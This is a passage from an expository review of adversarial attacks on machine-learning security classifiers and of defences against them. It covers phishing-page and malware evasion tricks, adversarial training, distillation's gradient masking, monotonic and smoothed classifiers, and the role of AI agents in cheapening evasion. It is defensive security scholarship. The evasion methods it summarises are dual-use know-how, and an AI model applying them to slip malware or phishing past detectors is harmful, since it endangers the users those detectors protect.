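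Real attackers can usually make more than subtle changes to an input. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Spammers design images from scratch to get past filters. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers, but could also cover the sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

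Gilmer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to malware and faces. A malware author can rewrite or encrypt a program and has no reason to keep the number of changed features small. At a guarded entrance, an impersonator would rather wear a convincing prosthetic mask than patterned glasses, because the mask might fool the guard as well as the camera. This argument is weaker for an unattended camera or an online identity check, where the attacker only has to fool software.

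Their main objection is to the limit on changes, so it does not apply equally to every attack. Android attacks that insert whole pieces of harmless code, for example, already let the attacker change a lot. The Cylance bypass also fits the argument, since it added conspicuous text and needed no gradient.

To learn what attackers actually do, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing-page detector that uses several image classifiers and that the slides describe as powered by deep learning. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that someone might have altered to evade the detector.

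The alterations were simple, and nothing suggested that the attackers had computed gradients to make them. They had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

The sample, however, contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A very successful adversarial example would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so analysts would never have received it for review. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell from a finished page whether its author used a gradient or guessed well. They conclude in their slides that they cannot yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

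A 2020 malware contest gave more direct evidence that simple methods can work. Detectors had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware and flag no more than 1% of harmless files. The winning detector, which combined signatures, machine learning and a defence against repeated queries, stopped 77% of the altered malware submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by using a well-known technique, hiding each malicious program inside another program. The contest does not show how well this technique would work against a commercial product that also monitors program behaviour.

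Attackers have even less reason to compute gradients against intrusion detectors, because outsiders can rarely see a detector's weights or verdicts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes simple changes as more practical, since they can be made without any knowledge of the model. The random delays that hid most of a Mirai scan's packets from Kitsune were one such change.

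Nasr and colleagues agree that adversarial examples are rarely the easiest way to achieve an attacker's goal, but present Gmail as an exception. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious, while misleading Gmail's router took a few bytes and a standard algorithm. They accept that an attacker might test random changes instead of computing gradients, and treat this as a version of the same attack with a less efficient search.

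Their reply shows that using a gradient can be practical when a company publishes the weights of a network on which its security depends, but not that criminals would have chosen this route. The demonstration still needed a PDF that antivirus scanners missed and a file without its usual extension, neither of which involved machine learning. Attackers can also search more slowly by making random changes, so the absence of gradients in criminal attacks would not prove that classifiers like Magika are safe.

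### What criminals are known to have done

The phishing pages are the clearest documented case of criminals evading a deployed classifier that uses machine learning. Spammers and video pirates have also been adapting to automated filters for years. The evidence suggests that these attackers rely on trial and error and knowledge of the field rather than the algorithms in research papers.

Reports of more technical attacks are scarce. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then contained more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts do not prove that few attacks occurred, because keyword searches can miss cases, companies have little reason to publicise successful attacks on their own products, and victims may not know that a classifier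 failed.

Lists of "real-world" attacks can also give the opposite impression, because some of the attacks were carried out by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, and separated out attacks that academics carried out without malice, even when the target was a real product. The Gmail demonstration and the Cylance bypass also came from researchers. CERT's note on Cylance warns that unskilled attackers could use the method, but reports no criminal use of it.

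The review has another category for attacks that defenders can largely prevent with measures outside machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which rely partly on such measures. Before a neural network judges a post's content, other layers check whether the posting is automated, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like an ordinary user. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer caught the post, and so learns little from each failed attempt. Gmail's extension rules were a similar measure and forced the attackers to send a less convincing file.

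### Whether AI agents lower the skill needed

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, could reduce the time needed to develop an attack. The laborious part of the attack Berlin describes is mostly software engineering, and agents can write code, test variants and study file formats. If an agent cut the 80 hours of development in the earlier example to eight, and defenders blocked the method after 100 files, the attacker would have spent an average of about six minutes per file instead of 49. A quick patch would then help defenders less, because attackers could develop a new method sooner.

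The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The finding concerns cyberattacks in general, not attacks on neural classifiers. It is consistent with lower development costs, but it does not show whether experts are working faster or beginners can now do an expert's job, since either would make attacks cheaper.

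Agents also make simple methods less work. A criminal could use an agent to compute adversarial examples without understanding the mathematics, but could just as well have it produce hundreds of rewritten programs or blurred logos and keep the ones that got past the classifier. Evasion therefore becomes more likely overall, though gradient attacks won't necessarily become more common. An attacker with an agent still needs access to the target's weights, a similar surrogate model or some way to observe the target's outputs.

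## Defences and how well they hold

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have repeatedly made classifiers harder to fool in experiments, according to McFadden and colleagues. During training, the defender alters inputs to fool the classifier, then trains it on those inputs with their correct labels.

### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has made the most damaging change to every input:

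min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x): L(F(x′), y) ]

Here Δ(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker can produce from x, and L is the loss of the classifier F when the correct label is y. The inner search finds the x′ in Δ(x) with the highest loss, and the outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

The one-neuron port-scan detector from the first section computes the score 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 and flags anything above zero. Suppose an attacker can lower each feature by up to 0.1. Lowering both by the full amount reduces the score by 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the largest possible reduction, so a scanner that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2 and goes undetected. Training could counter this by raising the constant from −3 to −2.7. The altered scanner would then score 0.1 and be flagged, but a harmless source that used to score −0.2 would also score 0.1 and cause a false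 alarm.

No formula gives the change to an input that most increases a large network's error, so the training program has to search for it with an attack such as projected gradient descent. The network learns to resist only the changes that this attack finds. The method is also slow, because a ten-step attack needs ten gradients before each weight update. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, put the training time for malware classifiers that read raw bytes at 8 to 12 times the normal time.

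A small amount of adversarial training may do little. Grosse and colleagues added 20, 100 or 250 altered apps to the training data of their Android networks and trained for one more pass. With 100 apps, the share of malware that misled one network fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose to 79%. These six-point changes may be due to chance, since the share for networks of the same design in the main experiment was 63%, ten points below the 73% here.

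### Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining

McFadden and colleagues went much further, retraining an Android detector over 15 rounds against the attack from *REPLICANT*. In each round they trained a new attacking policy against the current detector, collected every altered app that evaded it, and retrained the detector on those apps. In this version of the attack, the policy received the detector's malware score after each change and could make unlimited submissions. With a fixed amount of training, the policies found few new evasions after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the policies' training every five rounds.

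For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, then tested every hardened detector against both attacks. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Detector | Neural network? | Hardened with policy, attacked by policy | Hardened with policy, attacked by greedy search | Hardened with greedy search, attacked by policy | Hardened with greedy search, attacked by greedy search |
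|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | No | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Hardened support vector machine | No | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | No | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | Yes | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | Yes | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | Yes | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | Yes | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
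| Average | | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening with the learned policy brought average attack success below 17% for both attacks. The averages for the four neural networks alone are higher, at 12% and 23%, and the greedy search still got about half of the malware past HCC. Hardening with the greedy search protected the detectors much less. McFadden and colleagues explain that the greedy search keeps choosing from the same few changes, whereas a policy tries many while it learns, so the detector is trained on a wider variety.

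The hardened detectors were somewhat worse at classifying unaltered apps. In the first month of testing, their average F1 score was 74.8%, compared with 80.4% before hardening. DeepDrebin's score did not drop, while DRMD's fell from 76.8% to 65.9%.

The protection depended heavily on Δ(x), the set of changes used in training. In another test, the researchers hardened the detectors with half of the available pieces of harmless code, then gave the attacker the rest in stages. The attack success rate was 8.7% when the attacker had only the original half and 91.3% when it had all the pieces. The added pieces were similar in kind to the originals, so a detector may fail even if the attacker invents no new technique.

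Malware also changes over time, so detectors need updates. McFadden and colleagues updated theirs every month with 400 new apps, chosen because the detector was unsure about them, and measured the results over three years.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary apps | Success of attacker trained with scores | Success of attacker trained with yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hardened or updated | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
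| Updated monthly | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, with altered new malware in each update | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates gradually undid the hardening. Adding one round of adversarial training to each update prevented this with almost no loss in F1. But the attackers in this test kept the policies they had learned at the start instead of adapting to the hardened detectors. In the earlier test, where the attacker learned a new policy against each hardened detector, the success rate was 9.9% rather than 0.1%. The two tests covered different periods, but the gap suggests that the figures below 1% are too optimistic.

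### Using fewer features

Grosse and colleagues found that using fewer features usually made a malware classifier easier to mislead. When they trained a network only on features from the app's manifest, the share of malware that misled it rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. The attack could add only manifest features, so restricting the network to those features removed the evidence that the attacker could not change.

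Keeping only the most informative features did not help much either. With up to 1,600 of them, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed fewer additions, because each remaining feature had more influence on the output. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) reports a better result for a network with 500 selected features, against which the same attack succeeded 33% of the time. The paper suggests that the selection may have left the attack fewer useful changes, but it does not compare the network with one that had all the features.

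Removing the features that an attack exploits most can make a detector harder to evade. Han and colleagues ran their own attack against Kitsune, a neural intrusion detector, and measured how far it could push each feature towards a harmless value. They then removed the 20% of features that the attack exploited most. This cut evasion by more than 50% in most tests, and the F1 score on ordinary traffic changed by no more than 5%. They tested the defence with the same attack they had used to choose those features, so an attacker with other methods might do better.

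Features that are useful for detection are often ones an attacker can change. Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), in *TAD*, cite earlier work in which intrusion detectors raised more false alarms after researchers removed every feature an attacker could manipulate.

### How distillation failed

Distillation began as a way to pass the knowledge of a large network to a smaller one. As a defence, it trains a second network of the same size on the first network's output probabilities instead of on plain labels. The probabilities carry more information than the labels. For example, a 70% probability that an app is malicious indicates that it also resembles harmless apps. This was meant to make the second network generalise better and react less to small changes in its input.

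The method has a setting T, called the temperature. With two classes, let m be the network's raw score for "malicious" minus its raw score for "harmless". The probability of malware is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

A high temperature pulls probabilities towards 50%. The defender trains both networks at a high temperature and sets it back to 1 for use.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut attack success on images to around 5%. In Grosse and colleagues' malware tests, attack success fell only from about 64% to 38.5% at best, and the distilled networks missed considerably more ordinary malware. Podschwadt and Takabi found no added robustness on a set of 398 apps. On a larger set, their distilled network had a false-positive rate of 100%, which made it useless as a detector.

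Carlini and Wagner showed that distilled networks resist targeted attacks no better than unprotected ones, as Debicha and colleagues note. The formula explains why the defence had looked stronger. To give a probability of 95% at a temperature of 100, the network needs m/T = 3, so it learns to produce m = 300. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the probability p becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−300)), which a computer normally rounds to exactly 1. The slope of p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is now zero, so it no longer shows an attacker how to change the input.

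Carlini and Wagner's attack instead used the raw scores, which still vary normally with the input, so an attacker can follow them to the boundary at m = 0. Distillation had hidden the slope, but the attack could still reach the boundary.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. It can make a weak defence pass every test that uses standard attacks, so a convincing test needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs an attack specifically for it. The attacker that relearned its attack against each of McFadden and colleagues' hardened detectors comes close to this standard.

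Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's own defence shows how hard such results are to judge. It protects a neural network that uses 2,381 features to classify Windows programs. When the network is unsure about a file, the system rounds the features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second classifier. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time on average, compared with 28.6% against a network with adversarial training. The defence reduced accuracy on ordinary files by 0.4 percentage points, to 91.0%.

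The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the defence, and they report checks for gradient masking. But all their attacks used gradients, and they attribute their especially good results against Carlini and Wagner's attack to rounding, which disrupts gradients. An attack that queries the system without using gradients would be a better test. The researchers also altered lists of features rather than working programs.

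An evaluation should also vary the strength of the attack, since a detector that resists a change of 100 bytes may fail at 10,000. For *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and attacked them with changes ranging from a few bytes to megabytes. Detectors with hand-designed features performed best on almost every measure. Most of the deep networks that read files directly were accurate at first, but either became less accurate on newer files or failed after small changes.

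### Monotonic classifiers

Passing a test shows only that a defence holds against the attacks tried. Some classifiers have a mathematical proof that they resist every attack of a certain kind.

In a monotonic classifier, added content can never lower the malware score. If x′ has every feature of x and possibly more, then

score(x′) ≥ score(x)

A designer can forbid negative weights to guarantee that a network's output never falls when an input rises. If no w is negative, raising an input cannot lower the output of a neuron that computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), and the same is true of a stack of such neurons.

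The linear detector in the section on computing attacks gave a malicious file a score of 2.0, and the attacker lowered it to −0.4 by adding three features with negative weights. In a monotonic version, those weights would be zero or higher, so adding the features would leave the score at 2.0 or raise it. The same idea works for a network like MalConv, which keeps only each filter's strongest response. Bytes added at the end of a file can raise these responses but not lower them. If the later layers have no negative weights, the added bytes cannot make the file look more harmless.

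The drawback is that the monotonic classifier cannot treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. A legitimate administration tool might have the same suspicious features as the malware and the same three harmless ones. The ordinary detector scores it at −0.4 and passes it, while the monotonic one scores it at 2.0 or more and flags it. The defender must accept such false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more malware. Cylance had apparently treated certain programs as safe to avoid false alarms, and this weakness let copied text disguise malware.

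The proof does not cover attackers who remove, rewrite or compress the malicious part of a program. It also applies only to features whose values cannot fall when an attacker adds something. For example, adding ordinary traffic to a port scan lowers the share of connections that fail but not the number that fail. A monotonic detector could therefore safely use the number but not the share, though a scanner could still reduce the number by slowing down.

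### Smoothed classifiers

Smoothing replaces a classifier's single decision with a vote, and Ponte and colleagues describe two forms of it. De-randomised smoothing cuts a file into fixed-size chunks, classifies each one and takes the majority answer. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the whole file and takes a vote.

With chunks, the proof is a matter of counting. Let M chunks vote "malicious" and H vote "harmless". An attacker who overwrites k chunks can turn at most k votes, so the verdict is certain to stand if

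M − k > H + k

If 70 chunks are voted malicious and 30 harmless, an attacker can overwrite any 19 chunks with anything and the file will still count as malicious. An attacker who appends harmless chunks instead needs at least 40 to reach a tie. This is an improvement on MalConv, in which one added passage can outweigh the rest of the file.

The guarantee covers bytes that the attacker overwrites or appends. Inserting a few bytes near the beginning of the file moves everything after them, so nearly every chunk changes and the guarantee no longer applies. The vote can also be wrong without any attack on the classifier. If someone hides a small malicious component in a large, ordinary installer, most chunks are harmless, so the vote labels the whole file harmless.

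For randomised smoothing, suppose each copy keeps a random selection of the file's features and sets the others to zero. Let p be the share of all possible copies that the classifier calls malicious, and q the chance that a copy keeps at least one feature the attacker has changed. Only those copies can change their votes, so the verdict is safe if

p − q > 1/2

The defender cannot check every possible copy, so they estimate p, the share classified as malicious, from a sample. If 45 of 50 copies are classified as malicious, the Wilson interval, a standard statistical formula, gives a lower bound for p of about 79%, with 95% confidence. Suppose the features come in groups and each copy keeps a fifth of the groups. If the attacker changes one group, the chance q that a copy includes a changed group is 20%, and 79 − 20 = 59% is still a majority. If the attacker changes two groups, q rises to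 about 36%, which leaves only 43%, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is therefore narrow, and it requires the classifier to work from only a fifth of the evidence each time.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply the method to Windows programs, mainly with a tree model rather than a neural network. They divide 2,381 features into groups of about 50, keep 80% of the groups in each copy, add random noise to some of the remaining features and take a vote over 50 copies. Keeping most of the groups helps accuracy, but it also means that a changed group appears in 80% of the copies. The inequality above cannot hold when q is 80%, so removing groups cannot provide a guarantee by itself, and a proof would also have to rely on the noise.

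Their guarantee also applies to changes in the feature list. A single edit to a program can alter many features at once, so a proof that covers a certain distance between lists does not establish how much of a program the attacker may rewrite. Giri and colleagues list earlier certificates for other cases, including overwritten or appended bytes, one continuous run of bytes, and the features of PDF files, but none covers every change an attacker could make.

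Smoothed detectors have two practical drawbacks. First, changing the detection threshold might invalidate the proof, so Ponte and colleagues could not set theirs to a false-positive rate of 1%, as they did with ordinary detectors. An operator who needs very few false alarms would face the same limit. Second, voting takes more computing. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi put it at 4 to 22 times the normal amount, compared with 1.76 times for their own method.

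### Hardening intrusion detectors and face recognition

Adversarial training has worked less well on Kitsune than on Android detectors. Han and colleagues retrained Kitsune on the harmless-looking feature lists that their attack computes, labelled as malicious, and tested it on six kinds of attack traffic, including port scans. Retraining had a small and unstable effect. They explain that it makes such lists harder to compute but does not stop an attacker from altering packets to exploit weak features.

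Zhang and colleagues combined several defences for their three neural detectors. The networks voted on each connection and trained on one another's adversarial examples, while a separate program looked for series of suspiciously similar queries. The best attack had succeeded only 35.7% of the time before these defences were added, and with them detection rose to nearly 100% for most types of malicious traffic.

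Another approach is to train a second neural network to recognise altered traffic, without changing the intrusion detector. Debicha and colleagues trained such networks on four attacks, including DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary between classes. The table gives the share of altered NSL-KDD records that one of their networks detected.

| Trained on | One gradient step | Iterated gradient attack | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
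|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 99.6% | 84.1% | 70.6% | 51.0% |
| All four attacks | 94.4% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 58.1% |

The second network learned to recognise the traces of one attack much better than signs of alteration in general. Even when trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack, it missed over 40% of the records altered by that attack. The researchers also assumed that the attacker did not know about the second network, and they altered feature lists instead of real traffic.

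There is less evidence on hardened face recognition. In Cohen and Sharif's small test with printed glasses, adversarial training seemed to make impersonation harder but had little effect on dodging. Such a network might therefore work better at a locked door, where an attacker has to pass as someone enrolled, than for a watchlist, where the attacker only has to avoid being recognised. Retraining also changes the network's embeddings, so the operator has to process every enrolled person's photo again.

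### Protection outside the model

No tested method has made a classifier impossible to fool, so operators add other measures. Some apply widely, while others protect a particular weak point. The more specific measures include the secret key in Gmail's file-type classifier, liveness checks for faces and voices, and records of where training data came from.

**Combining several detectors** helps most when they miss different files. If three detectors each miss 30% of altered files and their errors are independent, only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the files get past all of them. If they all miss the same files, 30% get past. False alarms add up, so three detectors that each flag 1% of harmless files would together flag up to 3%. If their errors are independent, requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to about 0.03% but lets about 22% of altered files through.

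Real detectors often make the same errors because adversarial examples transfer between them. When Debicha and colleagues attached three detectors of altered traffic to successive layers of one network, combining their outputs hardly helped because the outputs were mostly the same. Detectors that use different evidence, such as a file's bytes and its behaviour, should do better. An attacker who can test a file against every detector in advance can still look for a version that passes them all, as four teams did with seven phishing detectors.

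**Limits on queries.** McFadden and colleagues' policy averaged 3.6 submissions per app when its surrogate closely resembled the target, and 7.4 across all surrogate-target pairs. A limit of two or three similar submissions would therefore stop some attacks, but apps prepared entirely on a surrogate got through 43% of the time with a single submission. Limits also do little against someone who spreads submissions over many accounts or owns a copy of the product.

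**Running files in isolation.** A sandbox forces the attacker to change what a program does as well as what it contains. It does not stop malware that behaves harmlessly once it detects the sandbox, or attacks that add extra system calls, as Digregorio and colleagues did against neural networks. Running every file would also take too much computing, so a file that looks harmless to faster checks may never reach the sandbox.

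**Human review.** People notice things that a classifier ignores, such as patterned glasses at a checkpoint or an attachment without its usual extension. But they can examine only a small part of the traffic. Checking the 10,980 alarms in the first section's invented example would take 915 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers also rarely see an adversarial example that the classifier confidently passed as harmless.
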